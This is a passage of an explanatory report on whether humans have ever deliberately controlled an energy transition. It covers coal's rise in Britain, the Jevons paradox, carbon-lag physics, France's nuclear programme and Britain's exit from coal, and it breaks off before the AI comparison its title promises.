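# Have humans ever controlled an energy transition? Fossil fuels, delayed harm and the comparison with AI

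## Energy transitions, delayed harm and what would count as control

An energy transition is a lasting change in the energy sources on which a society mainly relies. In the usual account, societies moved from wood to coal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, then to oil and natural gas in the twentieth, and are now moving towards solar and wind power. Modern transport, heating and industry developed using the fossil fuels (coal, oil and gas), and burning them releases carbon dioxide, the main gas behind global warming. People who debate how to govern artificial intelligence often cite this history as a warning. They argue that the benefits of fossil fuels came at once, the harm came later, and the world did not stop burning them. Testing that claim against particular cases requires some agreement about what a transition is, how late the harm comes, and what it would mean for anyone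 to have been in control.

### Shares and tonnes

A hypothetical country burns 10 million tonnes of coal a year, which supplies half its energy. Two generations later, it uses four times as much energy. It now burns 20 million tonnes of coal a year, but other sources have grown faster, so coal supplies only a quarter of the total. An economic historian could fairly say that the country has moved away from coal. A climate scientist could reply that its coal now produces twice as much carbon dioxide as before. Both are right, and they disagree only about whether "transition" should refer to coal's share of energy or to the amount burned.

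The real world looks much like this country. Coal supplied roughly half of the world's energy in 1900 and supplies about a quarter today, according to *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?*, an essay from The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research centre. Traditional biomass, mostly wood, fell from nearly all of the world's energy in 1800 to about 5%. Yet the use of every energy source rose in 2025, with coal up 0.7%, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). "Energy addition" is a more accurate term than "energy transition" when a new source grows and the old ones don't shrink.

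Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of science, thinks the history of energy is almost entirely one of new sources being added to old ones. In *The myth of energy transition* (2025), an interview with CNRS News, Fressoz argued that historians looked at each source's share of energy use because they wanted to explain economic growth, whereas forests and the climate respond to absolute amounts. World firewood production has doubled since 1960, to 2 billion cubic metres a year. By Fressoz's account, American atomic scientists of the 1950s to 1970s used the phrase "energy transition" for a shift to nuclear breeder reactors that they expected to take three or four centuries, and President Jimmy Carter popularised it in a television address in 1977. The Breakthrough Institute essay objects that the world's population is about eight times what it was at the start of the industrial revolution,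 and that most of the wood burned for fuel today goes to people too poor to buy anything better. Rich countries did stop depending on wood. This is a good answer to the question of how economies develop, but Fressoz has the better measure for climate harm, because the damage depends on the number of tonnes emitted.

Whether an energy transition appears to be under way can depend on the measure, even within a single year. In 2025 solar, wind and other renewables supplied 34% of the world's electricity and coal 33%, the first time since 1919 that coal had come second, and coal-fired generation fell, according to Energy Connects' *Renewables Topped Coal in Global Power Mix in 2025, Ember Says* (2026). Fossil fuels still supplied 86.2% of energy across all uses that year, which Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* reports as a record low. Fressoz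 grants that electricity is undergoing a transition, but adds that electricity accounts for only 40% of emissions. The 86.2% figure counts the energy in fuel before it is burned, and about two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat, so the figure overstates fossil fuels' share of useful work. An article in The Conversation put the fossil share at 82% in 2022, down from 87% in 2000. The difference between the 2022 and 2025 figures almost certainly comes from a different accounting convention, not a rise in the fossil share.

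### How late the harm comes

Carbon dioxide accumulates. Land and ocean have taken up about half of what people emitted over the past decade, and the rest has stayed in the air. Warming therefore follows the running total of emissions, whatever the amount in any one year. The United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC, put the relationship in its 2021 assessment at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C:

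warming in °C ≈ 0.45 × total carbon dioxide emitted, in thousands of billions of tonnes

People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which by this rule gives 2.39 × 0.45, or a little under 1.1°C of warming. The rule is an approximation. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (*flat10MIP*, 2025) ran climate models with emissions held constant near today's rate for a century and found slightly less warming per tonne than in older experiments, where emissions kept growing.

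Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted, so scientists can work out a carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit for a given chance of staying under a given temperature. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, 150 billion tonnes remain, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency of an annual international count. The same count projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, and at that rate the budget would last less than four years. Halving emissions would slow the warming but not end it, because the total stops growing only at net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit.

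Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, found that warming from a single release of carbon dioxide peaked after a median of 10.1 years, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. They combined 15 model-based descriptions of how carbon dioxide leaves the air, 20 estimates of how strongly the climate responds to it and 20 of how slowly the ocean warms, then followed a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon for a century in each of the 6,000 combinations. A common answer, including among scientists, used to be that an emission took forty years or more to have its effect, and Ricke and Caldeira note that one of them had previously said "several decades".

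After a release of carbon dioxide, the ocean at first absorbs much of the extra heat, but it absorbs less as it warms, and the surface temperature rises. Meanwhile, the ocean and plants absorb the extra carbon dioxide, which weakens the heating. The temperature peaks when these two effects balance, then falls very slowly. In the median case, 82% of the peak warming remained a century after the release.

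Warming peaks later after a larger release of carbon dioxide. Zickfeld and Herrington (2015), in *The time lag between a carbon dioxide emission and maximum warming increases*, found that warming peaked after 31 years for a release of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and after 785 years for 5,000 billion. For the smaller release, 93% of the peak warming had arrived within ten years, so the date of its peak matters less than it seems to.

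Hausfather (2021), in *Will global warming ‘stop’ as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*, traces the belief in a long lag to early climate models. These models could not simulate the carbon cycle, so researchers held the concentration of carbon dioxide constant, and the simulated temperature rose slowly for centuries. But a constant concentration requires continued emissions, at about 30% of the current rate, to replace what land and ocean absorb. If emissions stop, the concentration falls, and the resulting cooling effect roughly cancels the remaining warming from the ocean. In a comparison of Earth system models, the temperature fifty years after emissions stopped had fallen by an average of 0.03°C, with individual models ranging from 0.3°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming. This may not hold in a much hotter world. In preliminary results, Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *State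 Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, found little further change when emissions stopped at up to about 2°C of warming, but most models kept warming when emissions stopped at higher temperatures.

So the physical lag is only about a decade. Damage grows more slowly, partly because each year's emissions add only about 0.02°C of warming, and partly because ice sheets and the deep ocean take centuries to respond. Even if warming stops at 1.5°C, the IPCC expects the sea to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years, though it has low confidence in the exact figures. Natural swings in the climate can also hide the trend for a while, as they partly did between 1998 and 2012.

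There is also a political lag, the time between a credible warning and effective action. Physics does not fix its length. Governments agreed a climate treaty in 1992, but fossil emissions reached a record high in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

So "benefits now, harm later" is only partly true. Most of the harm from fossil fuels falls on later people, because the warming lasts and each new emission adds to it. But some of it reaches the people who burned the fuel. Ricke and Caldeira conclude that people who avoid an emission will see some of the benefit within their lifetimes. Even a purely selfish generation would therefore have had a reason to cut emissions, if its members could act together.

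### Why a foreseen harm can continue

Humanity usually can't act as one. A country that burns coal gets all of the energy but suffers only a fraction of the harm from the resulting warming, because the rest falls on other countries. This creates a collective action problem, in which each country does better by not cutting emissions even though all would do better if all cut. A country that leaves the cutting to others and still benefits from the milder climate is free riding.

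Discounting means reducing a future gain or loss by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, to compare it with one today. At 3% a year, a $100 loss a century from now counts as about $5. At 1%, it counts as about $37. A difference of two percentage points can therefore determine whether an expensive policy looks worthwhile.

Lock-in means that existing plant, networks, skills and interests make it hard to change course. A power station that is already paid for is cheap to keep running, and its workers and investors will defend it. Energy sources also depend on one another. Fressoz points out that in 2020 three-quarters of the world's steel was made by burning about a billion tonnes of coal, and cars and wind turbines both need steel. Vaclav Smil, an energy historian cited in The Conversation, calculated that past transitions took 50 to 75 years to spread through societies.

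The political scientist Thomas Hale has tried to explain how time adds to these difficulties. Hale's book *Long Problems* is about problems whose causes and effects span more than one human generation (Blavatnik School, 2024, Hale's department at Oxford). Climate change is the main example, but pensions and the upkeep of infrastructure also qualify. In an interview, *Governing long problems* (Maertens, 2024), Hale named three obstacles. The first is that the people a problem hurts usually push for a remedy, but future people cannot, and others have to guess at their interests, which Hale calls "shadow interests". The second is that institutions have to be durable to work, but then fall behind as the problem changes. The UN climate institutions have never updated their 1992 definition of which countries count as industrialised. The third is the "early action paradox". A long problem calls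 for action before its effects are felt, when uncertainty is high and few voters care, which makes action easier for opponents to block.

The physics above weakens the first of these a little, because some of the people whom today's emissions will hurt are alive and can vote, but it does not affect the other two. Hale is less pessimistic than the list suggests, and points to measures that governments already use, such as a commissioner for future generations in Wales and independent offices that estimate the long-run cost of budgets. Hale does not think any of them is enough alone.

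### Four questions about control

"Control" could mean almost anything from a nudge to complete command. The cases in the following sections all face the same four questions.

1. Was the harm foreseen?
2. Did an identifiable body decide to do something about it?
3. Did the outcome differ from what prices and technology alone would have brought?
4. Did the decision hold when it became costly?

This report counts a case as control when all four answers are yes. The second question excludes accidents. According to CSIRO, global fossil emissions fell by 3.3% around the dissolution of the Soviet Union, by 1.5% in the financial crisis of 2009 and by 5.7% in the pandemic year of 2020, and rose again each time. Nobody chose those falls as climate policy. The 0.4% drop projected for 2026 is harder to classify because it is due partly to solar and wind power and partly to a war that raised oil prices.

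The third question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the decision. Prices alone can greatly change how much of a fuel people use. The Energy Institute reports that American coal consumption rose by 10% in 2025, after gas prices rose by half and power companies switched to coal. If gas prices had fallen instead, a government with a coal policy might have taken credit for the resulting drop in coal use. The best evidence is usually a comparison with similar countries that decided differently, or a change that came sooner than costs would explain.

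As for the fourth, Hale argues in *Long Problems*, in a passage Milan quotes in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*, that supporters of a long-term policy have to defend it permanently, while opponents need to win only once. A law that has not yet cost anybody much has not been tested in this way.

If any deliberate influence counts as control, people have controlled energy transitions many times. A historian writing in The Conversation describes how political decisions, zoning rules and competition led America to settle on the petrol car. Climate damage was not among the reasons for those choices, so they fail the first question. If control required preventing all or most of the harm, few policies of any kind would pass. The four questions set a standard between these two. A policy can meet it despite coming decades late and leaving a lot of damage, which some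 readers will find too generous.

They also leave open whose control is at issue. The Breakthrough Institute essay argues that there are no global energy transitions, "only local and national transitions", because governments, resources and power grids are national. That seems right about where decisions are made, but warming depends on the world total, which can rise even as some countries cut their emissions. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025. Over roughly the same decade, the world's fossil emissions rose by about 0.9% a year. Some of the national cuts also came partly from moving emissions abroad. The essay notes that rich countries reduced coal use in heavy industry mainly by buying from places that still burn it, above all China. The European Union produces 6% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. If it stopped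 tomorrow, and held to that at great cost, it would satisfy all four questions while the sources of the other 94% remained.

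## Britain's shift to coal, and the adding of new fuels to old

Britain was the first country to rely mainly on coal, after centuries of complaints about the smoke. In 1307 Edward I ordered London's kilns to stop burning "sea coal". In the order, quoted in *15. A Lump of Coal* (Shread-Hewitt, 2025), he blamed it for "an intolerable smell" and for injury to people's health. Sea coal was ordinary mineral coal. In *The Environmental Policy of Charles I*, Cavert (2014) thinks the name made sense to Londoners because ships brought it from the north-east, whereas charcoal came from nearer the city.

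Popular accounts exaggerate the order. *London's historic pea-soupers* dates it to 1272 and says offenders were tortured or executed. But *How coal played a part in medieval air pollution* (2019) describes a ban on sea coal only in kilns, where lime burners worked, and Shread-Hewitt repeats the story of one execution without citing a source.

Whatever the penalty, the king's order had little effect. Enforcement was weak, and coal gave manufacturers more heat, faster, than wood did, according to the Museum of London. Wood also became more expensive as London grew and the nearby woods shrank. *Air Pollution and Fuel Crises in Preindustrial London, 1250-1650* (Te Brake, 1975) studies the smoke and the fuel shortages together. Both eased after plague killed a large part of London's population in 1348 and 1349. Demand for fuel fell, woodland recovered, and complaints about coal smoke became rare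 until the sixteenth century, when the city was growing again.

According to Cavert, Charles I made a narrower attempt in the 1620s and 1630s to keep smoky industries, above all large breweries, away from the court at Westminster, with "very partial" success. The brewers fought back, distributing £275 at court in 1637, when their company's charter was under threat. In 1624 they had spent only a few shillings on following a bill against them. London imported about 283,000 tons of coal in 1637–38. In the first decade of the eighteenth century, all of Holland imported only 30,000 to 40,000 tons of British coal a year.

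### Firewood, chimneys and steam

By about 1600, heat from wood cost Londoners roughly twice as much as heat from coal, according to the economic historian Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009). But households that switched needed a narrow chimney and a grate, because a coal fire in an open medieval hall filled the room with sulphurous smoke. London's builders were putting up thousands of new houses, which gave them the chance to experiment. Once a house had a coal grate, its owner had little reason to go back to wood, a domestic example of lock-in.

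The steam engine came a century later and began as a mining tool. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine, and drier mines could go deeper and produce more coal. The engine wasted most of its fuel, but this hardly mattered at a pit, where coal was nearly free. From the 1770s James Watt's engine did the same work with much less fuel, which made steam worth using further from the pits. Ironmasters had meanwhile learned to smelt with coke, made from coal, instead of charcoal.

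British coal output was around 3 million tons a year in 1700, 15 million in 1800 and more than 60 million by the mid-1850s. It peaked at 287 million tons in 1913. About a third of that left the country as exports or as fuel for ships, and more than a million people worked in the mines.

Much of the harm from coal, such as smoke and mining accidents, was immediate, but the people who suffered it often weren't the ones with the most to gain. *The Accumulation of Energies* (Bickhardt, 2025), a review of Fressoz's history of energy, reports that collapsing roofs killed one European miner in a thousand each year in the late nineteenth century. Mine owners paid by the ton of coal, so miners earned nothing for time spent propping up the roof.

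### Prices or power

The historian E. A. Wrigley explains Britain's shift to coal by the limits of its land. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), he describes earlier societies as "organic" economies, which got nearly all their heat and muscle power from plants. A country can grow only so much in a year, and fuel, food and fodder compete for the same land. Coal removed that limit because it is a stock built up over millions of years. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal burned in England and Wales with firewood would have taken about a third of their land in 1800, and about one and a half times their total land area in 1850.

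Allen's explanation rests on relative prices. British wages were high and British coal was very cheap, so a machine that burned a lot of coal to save a little labour paid for itself in Britain but lost money in France. Engineers then improved the machine until it was profitable elsewhere too. Cavert lists Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey among the historians who disagree that coal was an important cause of British industrialisation.

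Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, thinks price does not explain the shift to coal. His *Fossil Capital* (2016) is mainly about the cotton industry in the 1820s and 1830s, when mill owners moved from water wheels to steam even though, Malm argues, water was still plentiful and usually cheaper. A water mill had to stand by a suitable river, often in a valley where the owner had to bring in workers and house them, and could not easily replace them if they went on strike. Owners could build a steam mill in a town full of people looking for work. Shared reservoirs would have made water power more reliable, but mill owners would have had to split the cost and accept common rules about when the water ran. One such scheme, on the River Irwell near Manchester, failed because mill owners were unwilling to cooperate, a collective action problem like those described in the previous section.

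Fressoz disputes much of this in the introduction to *More and More and More* (2024). Most coal in nineteenth-century Britain heated homes and industrial furnaces, with mechanical power second, and firewood prices had been pushing people towards coal since the seventeenth century. Steam did not replace water power either. The textile industry's use of water power stayed level through the nineteenth century, and steam spread most where mills already crowded the rivers, as in Manchester. In Massachusetts, textile owners prospered on water power alone. French statistics for 1860 show that half of the firms with a steam engine also had another engine, usually a water wheel or turbine.

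Given these objections, Malm explains well why some cotton masters preferred steam, but poorly why Britain burned coal. The country was already mining well over 15 million tons a year before the strikes and mill colonies he describes. Bickhardt fairly replies in Malm's defense that Fressoz's own material is full of class conflict, such as the Colorado strike of 1913 in which miners demanded pay for timbering, and that Fressoz gives it little weight.

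The explanations differ most on whether anyone chose the shift to coal. In Wrigley's account nobody did. People escaped a limit that few of them understood, and the economists of the day did not expect growth to last. In Allen's, thousands of householders and manufacturers each chose based on price, but nobody decided the national total. A government could still have changed the price, and Parliament did tax coal coming into London after the Great Fire of 1666, but only to pay for rebuilding the city. Malm does identify people who made a choice, but they were choosing a workforce, and their use of coal followed from that. None of the three describes a body weighing the benefits of coal against its harm.

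### Jevons and the cheaper engine

The most famous Victorian warning about coal concerned running out of it. William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that Britain's wealth depended on cheap coal, and that coal would become more expensive as miners had to dig deeper. He also argued that more efficient engines would make the coal run out sooner. When an engine needs less coal to do the same work, the work becomes cheaper, people want more of it, and total coal use can rise. Economists call this increase in demand the rebound effect, and the extreme case, in which fuel use ends up higher than before, the Jevons paradox.

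Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that an improved engine needs half as much coal for each unit of work, that coal is the only cost, and that its price stays the same. The cost of the work halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, demand for work is multiplied by 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. Each unit takes half the coal, so

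total coal use = 2.83 × 0.5 ≈ 1.41 times the old amount

which is a rise of about 41%. In general, if fuel per unit of work falls to a fraction *k* of its old value and the elasticity is *e*, fuel use changes by a factor of *k* to the power (1 − *e*).

The formula also shows when Jevons's argument fails. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the extra demand cancels the saving. At 0.5, total coal use falls by about 29%. Elasticity is often low once people have enough of something; a family with a warm house does not heat it twice as much because heating is half the price. The argument also weakens when fuel is only part of the cost. If coal makes up half the cost of the work, halving the coal needed lowers the price by only a quarter, and total coal use drops by 23% even with an elasticity of 1.5. A government can also prevent the effect by taxing coal. If the tax doubles the price of coal while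 the engine's efficiency doubles, the work costs the same as before, so people want the same amount and coal use halves. Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026), a socialist reply to Fressoz, argues more broadly that rebound is a tendency of markets left to themselves, which collective decisions about consumption could override.

Jevons pointed to Scottish ironmasters, who cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863 while their total coal use grew tenfold. But Scotland also found new ore and had new railways to build in those years, so furnace efficiency doesn't explain the whole rise. A 2007 review led by Steve Sorrell for the UK Energy Research Centre found that direct rebound usually cancels less than 30% of the expected saving for household heating and driving in rich countries today. The paradox was far more likely to hold for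 industrial steam in 1865, because demand for cheap power was nowhere near satisfied.

Jevons argued that growth in coal output could not continue, because at the recent rate of 3.5% a year output would reach 2,607 million tons by 1961. Actual output in 1961 was under 200 million tons. As Fressoz recounts in *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil*, Jevons's son Herbert predicted in 1915 that British coal use would peak around 2100 at 400 million tonnes a year. It peaked in the 1950s at a little over half that.

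Politicians took the elder Jevons seriously. In 1866 William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, used the coal warning to argue for paying down the national debt, reasoning that a generation using up its descendants' coal should at least leave them less debt. A royal commission reported in 1871 that the coal would last for centuries, and neither it nor Gladstone tried to make Britain burn less.

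### The old fuels kept growing

Other countries followed Britain into coal, and then into oil and gas. York and Bell (2019), in *Energy transitions or additions*, examined the two changes usually called transitions, when coal overtook biomass in the nineteenth century and when oil overtook coal in the twentieth. They argue that "addition" is a better term because use of the older source kept growing in both cases. They found the same pattern in recent data on renewables, which were adding to the total energy supply without replacing fossil fuels. Resources for the Future's *The New Climate Math* (2018) reached a similar conclusion about the past 200 years.

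The table gives world energy use in exajoules. One exajoule is about the heat from burning 34 million tonnes of good coal. The figures are rounded and come from Our World in Data, which combines Vaclav Smil's historical estimates with the Energy Institute's modern ones.

| | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and other traditional biomass | 20 | 26 | 22 | 27 | 45 | 40 |
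| Coal | 0.3 | 2 | 21 | 45 | 99 | 165 |
| Oil | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 20 | 154 | 199 |
| Gas | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 8 | 86 | 149 |

Coal use rose slightly in 2025, to about 166 exajoules. York and Bell are plainly right about coal after the arrival of oil. Wood fits their account less clearly. By these estimates, the world burned somewhat less wood in 1900 than in 1850, and somewhat less in 2024 than in 2000, but nobody has ever measured firewood well and the declines may not be real.

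In *More and More and More*, Fressoz goes further than York and Bell, arguing that new fuels add to old ones and also create demand for them, a relationship Fressoz calls symbiosis. The best example is the wooden pit prop. For most of the industrial era, timber held up the rock above coal seams, and it bent and needed regular replacement. In the early twentieth century British mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of it a year, Fressoz told CNRS News, while a century earlier the whole country had burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. Props also need bigger trees than firewood does, and so about four times as much land. Miners needed fuel for light too, and in the 1860s each used about 60 kilos of lamp oil or candles a year to dig about 200 tonnes of coal. Oil later created demand for coal, which was used to make the steel in rigs, pipes and cars, and diesel machines made both coal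 and timber cheaper to extract.

At the lower end of the range, the mines used less wood for props than the nation had once burned, though Fressoz sometimes states as fact that they used more. The energy in the wood matters more than its volume. A cubic metre of softwood holds roughly 8 billion joules, so even 4.5 million cubic metres of props contained only as much heat as little more than a million tonnes of coal, and they helped to bring up 287 million tonnes. Fressoz is right that coal did not spare the forests, but it also gave Britain far more energy than they could have supplied, as Wrigley argues.

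How strong a barrier symbiosis is depends partly on whether people can engineer it away, and one fuel's dependence on another can be essential but small. Mines replaced most of their timber with metal props, rock bolts and, from the mid-1960s, powered roof supports, according to a passage from Fressoz's book quoted in Jacobin. Railways treated their wooden sleepers with creosote, a coal product, which made them last for decades instead of a few years. Fressoz calls the later history of coal and timber a "gradual disengagement", in a passage that Pirani, a historian of energy, cites in a generally admiring review.

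### What the world totals hide

Nafeez Ahmed, a writer on energy and systems change, objects that world use of a fuel can keep rising while country after country gives it up. In *The Delusion of “No Energy Transition”*, he points out that wood supplied about 90% of American energy in 1850 and 3% by the mid-twentieth century, and calls this an absolute decline. Those figures are shares, but the amount also fell, by more than half between 1870 and 1960, according to the US government's historical series. Wood use has since risen, and Fressoz says the United States now burns twice as much wood as in 1960.

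Ahmed gives a better figure for East Asia, where emissions from household wood fuel fell by 60% between 1990 and 2019 as families switched to gas and electricity. Over the same period, wood use in sub-Saharan Africa nearly doubled because the population grew quickly and many people had no affordable alternative. This weakens the symbiosis argument as applied to firewood. Some of the growth depends on newer fuels, since lorries carry charcoal into African cities, but most probably does not.

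In *The trouble with transitioning*, the economic historian Adam Tooze tries to reconcile the two views, accepting that transitions happen in particular sectors and regions, such as American transport, but not as a general rule. Even within a sector, a decline can be misleading if the fuel is burned elsewhere. American homes and businesses replaced coal with electricity, oil and gas, while power stations burned more coal to make the electricity. National figures can also leave out coal burned abroad to make imports. France's nuclear programme and Britain's exit from coal power produced real declines at home, but Fressoz estimates that including the coal behind Britain's imports would raise its consumption from 9 million tonnes a year to around 50 million. Jacobin replies that this trade explains less than people suppose, since 88% of China's emissions are still its own after adjusting for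 exports.

Another objection is that energy use grew in the past for reasons that may not continue. Jacobin names two, the spread of industrialisation from Europe to East Asia and the growth of the world's population. Population will probably peak at around ten billion, and no country industrialises for ever. Dividing the figures in the table by population tests part of this objection. Traditional biomass fell from about 20 billion joules per person in 1800 to about 5 billion in 2024, so its total use grew only because the population did. Coal rose from about 13 billion joules per person in 1900 to 20 billion. Population growth alone therefore can't explain the rise in coal use, and a stable population would not by itself bring it down.

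In the preface to *More and More and More*, Fressoz denies that history makes a transition impossible. In the CNRS interview, Fressoz also accepts that solar power produces relatively little carbon dioxide, even though it requires steel, cement and silicon. The dispute is about what to infer from the lack of a precedent. Fressoz wants people to stop taking comfort from the supposed shift from wood to coal, because leaving fossil fuels in a few decades would be a deliberate "amputation" of more than three-quarters of the world's energy. Tooze agreed in the London Review of Books, but regretted that the book stops in the early 1990s, before cheap green technology began to change parts of the energy system. In a published reply, Fressoz insisted that green technologies still have symbiotic relationships with fossil fuels.

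The same quarter-century also brought China's enormous growth in coal use, so Tooze's complaint can support either side. Neither side has historical evidence of what happens when states set out to remove an old fuel, because hardly any government was trying to reduce the world's use of coal when oil and gas spread. The record shows only that a new fuel does not remove an old one by itself. The history of whaling gives a hint of what deliberate action can do. Hunters killed about three times as many sperm whales in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth, using diesel ships and selling the whale oil for lubricants and other products, even though petroleum is supposed to have saved the whales by replacing whale oil in lamps. Fressoz credits the end of the trade to the ban on whaling that campaigners won, with jojoba oil as a substitute.

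### The four questions

People knew about the smoke from the start, and by 1865 they also had a serious warning about coal running out, but when British coal output peaked in 1913, no government regarded warming as a harm. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would heat the planet, but he expected this to take a very long time and thought a milder climate would be welcome. Britain's shift to coal therefore fails the first question for warming, the damage that now matters most, and the other three hardly apply.

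The answers are different for smoke. Edward I and Charles I were identifiable deciders who acted on a known harm. But Edward's order hardly changed what Londoners burned, and Charles's campaign cleared only some of the air around the court. Neither could offer lime burners and brewers much in place of coal. Smith, in *John Evelyn and London Air*, dates the first effective step against London's coal fires to the Clean Air Act of 1956, nearly 650 years after Edward's order. According to The Victorian Web, the great smog of December 1952 forced the government to act. The Act let councils ban smoke from whole districts, and most households that had to convert their fireplaces got back a large part of the cost. Gas, electricity and smokeless fuel were available by then. There is a good case for answering yes to all four questions about this policy, although the switch to gas and electricity would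 have cleared some of the air anyway. But the policy controlled only smoke, and power stations with tall chimneys could go on burning coal.

Britain responded to fears of coal exhaustion with a royal commission and a plan for the national debt. Coal output fell after 1913 because of war, lost export markets and competition from oil, none of which anyone had arranged for the sake of later generations. The worldwide growth of coal, oil and gas was even less the result of anyone's decision. Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist who in the 1970s drew smooth curves of one fuel replacing another, wrote that the system behaved as though it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock" (quoted by Gross and Needham in *Toward a New Energy History*). The world burned more than twice as much coal in 2024 as in the 1970s, although Marchetti's curves had shown it fading away.

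## France's nuclear programme and Britain's exit from coal power

Governments directed two of the fastest fuel changes on record. France replaced most of the oil and coal in its power stations with nuclear energy in about fifteen years. Britain, which had opened the world's first coal-fired power station in 1882, closed its last one on 30 September 2024. Both changes affected only electricity, and drivers in both countries continued to burn oil.

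### The Messmer plan

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut exports to punish countries that supported Israel, and crude oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. France met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil, according to *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* in Works in Progress, whereas Britain and West Germany had plenty of coal. On 6 March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a crash programme of nuclear power stations. Course notes from ENS (2011), a Paris university, give the targets as about 80 stations by 1985 and 170 by 2000, with nuclear power meeting 70% of electricity demand by 1985.

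Engineers had agreed on a large programme before the oil crisis. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, traces the main choices to the PEON commission, an advisory body where the state electricity company EDF, the atomic energy commission and the ministries settled their differences. Many of those involved had trained at the same elite engineering schools. In 1970 they ended a long quarrel over reactor types by abandoning a French gas-cooled design in favour of the pressurised water reactor, which the American company Westinghouse licensed. The oil shock then led the whole government to back their plan.

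Parliament had very little say in France's nuclear programme. François Mitterrand campaigned for president in 1981 on a promise to halt new reactor orders and hold a referendum, but after he won, the promised national debate shrank to two days in parliament, and policy hardly changed. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, says that senior civil servants and the industry took all the fundamental decisions without public debate. In April 1975, the mayor of Flamanville, a village on the Normandy coast where EDF wanted to build, arranged a local vote. The prefect, the state's representative, forbade the word "referendum", according to *Plea for moratorium French atomic power plan produces much opposition*, a newspaper report from that month on Papers Past.

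EDF ordered reactors in large batches of the same design. Of the 58 it built, 34 produced about 900 megawatts each, 20 produced 1,300 and the last four 1,500. Marcel Boiteux, EDF's chief, recalled that when an engineer had a clever idea for an improvement, he would answer that "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing". The average reactor took 76 months to build, against 108 in an American sample used by Grubler. Three-quarters of the capacity came into service between 1980 and 1990. Nuclear power supplied about 65% of French electricity in 1985, close to the target, and nearly 80% by 2000. A drawback of standard designs is that many reactors can share one fault. In 2022 EDF shut a large part of its fleet to look for cracked pipes, and output fell to its lowest in more than thirty years.

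The whole programme cost about €230 billion in 2008 money, including research, fuel and running costs up to 2000. This comes to about 3 euro cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity produced, at a discount rate of 5%. But reactors became more expensive to build as the programme went on. Grubler estimates that, after inflation, a kilowatt of capacity cost about 3.5 times as much in the last reactors as in the first, and blames the move to larger and increasingly French designs. He inferred the construction costs from EDF's yearly spending. The French national audit office published costs for each plant in 2012, and its figures suggest that construction costs roughly doubled.

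The planners also built too much. In 1973 PEON expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours (750 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2000, but the country used 430 terawatt-hours. EDF's debt reached nearly twice its annual turnover in the early 1980s. The company tried to use up the surplus by exporting power and promoting electric heating, which builders put into two-thirds of new homes. A small circle of experts could act quickly and stick to a plan, but outsiders had little chance of correcting its forecasts and could not see what the reactors had cost until 2000.

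France's carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly a quarter between 1980 and 1990. The Breakthrough Institute's *What's the Best Historical Comparison to Climate Change* calls France's nuclear programme one of the fastest decarbonisations ever. Climate had no part in the decision to build it. The government wanted secure energy after an oil price shock that people had already felt, so it did not have to ask voters to pay now for a benefit to their grandchildren. The programme only partly achieved this security, because cars and lorries still needed oil. In 2007 the French used more oil per person than the Italians, who had no working reactors.

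### Smoke, mines and gas in Britain

Britain's move away from coal also began with an immediate harm. In December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London for four days. The smog killed about 4,000 people, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*, and some later estimates are as high as 12,000. Parliament still took more than three years to pass the Clean Air Act of 1956, the smoke-control law described in the previous section.

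Total coal use peaked in the same year at 221 million tonnes, then fell as homes, railways and factories changed to other fuels. But power stations burned more coal, increasingly at large rural sites near the mines. Coal-fired generation kept growing until 1980, and in 1990 coal still produced 65% of the country's electricity.

Meanwhile, the mines were closing. Britain had more than 700,000 miners in the 1950s, fewer than 300,000 by the mid-1970s and fewer than 50,000 by 1990, after Margaret Thatcher's government defeated a year-long strike against pit closures. Gibbs, a historian interviewed by Carbon Brief, says that miners who lost their jobs before the 1970s could mostly find work in manufacturing. Those who lost them after the strike often could not, and many former mining towns are still poor. The government wanted to defeat the union and cut subsidies, not to protect the climate,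 but the closures removed a group that would have had good reason to resist climate policy later.

Britain's power companies began replacing coal with gas in the 1990s, in what became known as the "dash for gas". The government privatised the electricity industry in 1990, gas was getting cheaper, and a new type of turbine produced more electricity from the same amount of gas. European rules against acid rain also made coal more expensive to burn. Coal's share of electricity halved to 32% by 2000, while gas generation rose from almost nothing to nearly 150 terawatt-hours a year. Companies were choosing the cheaper fuel, and when gas prices rose after 2000, coal's decline stopped for more than a decade.

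### A law to bind later governments

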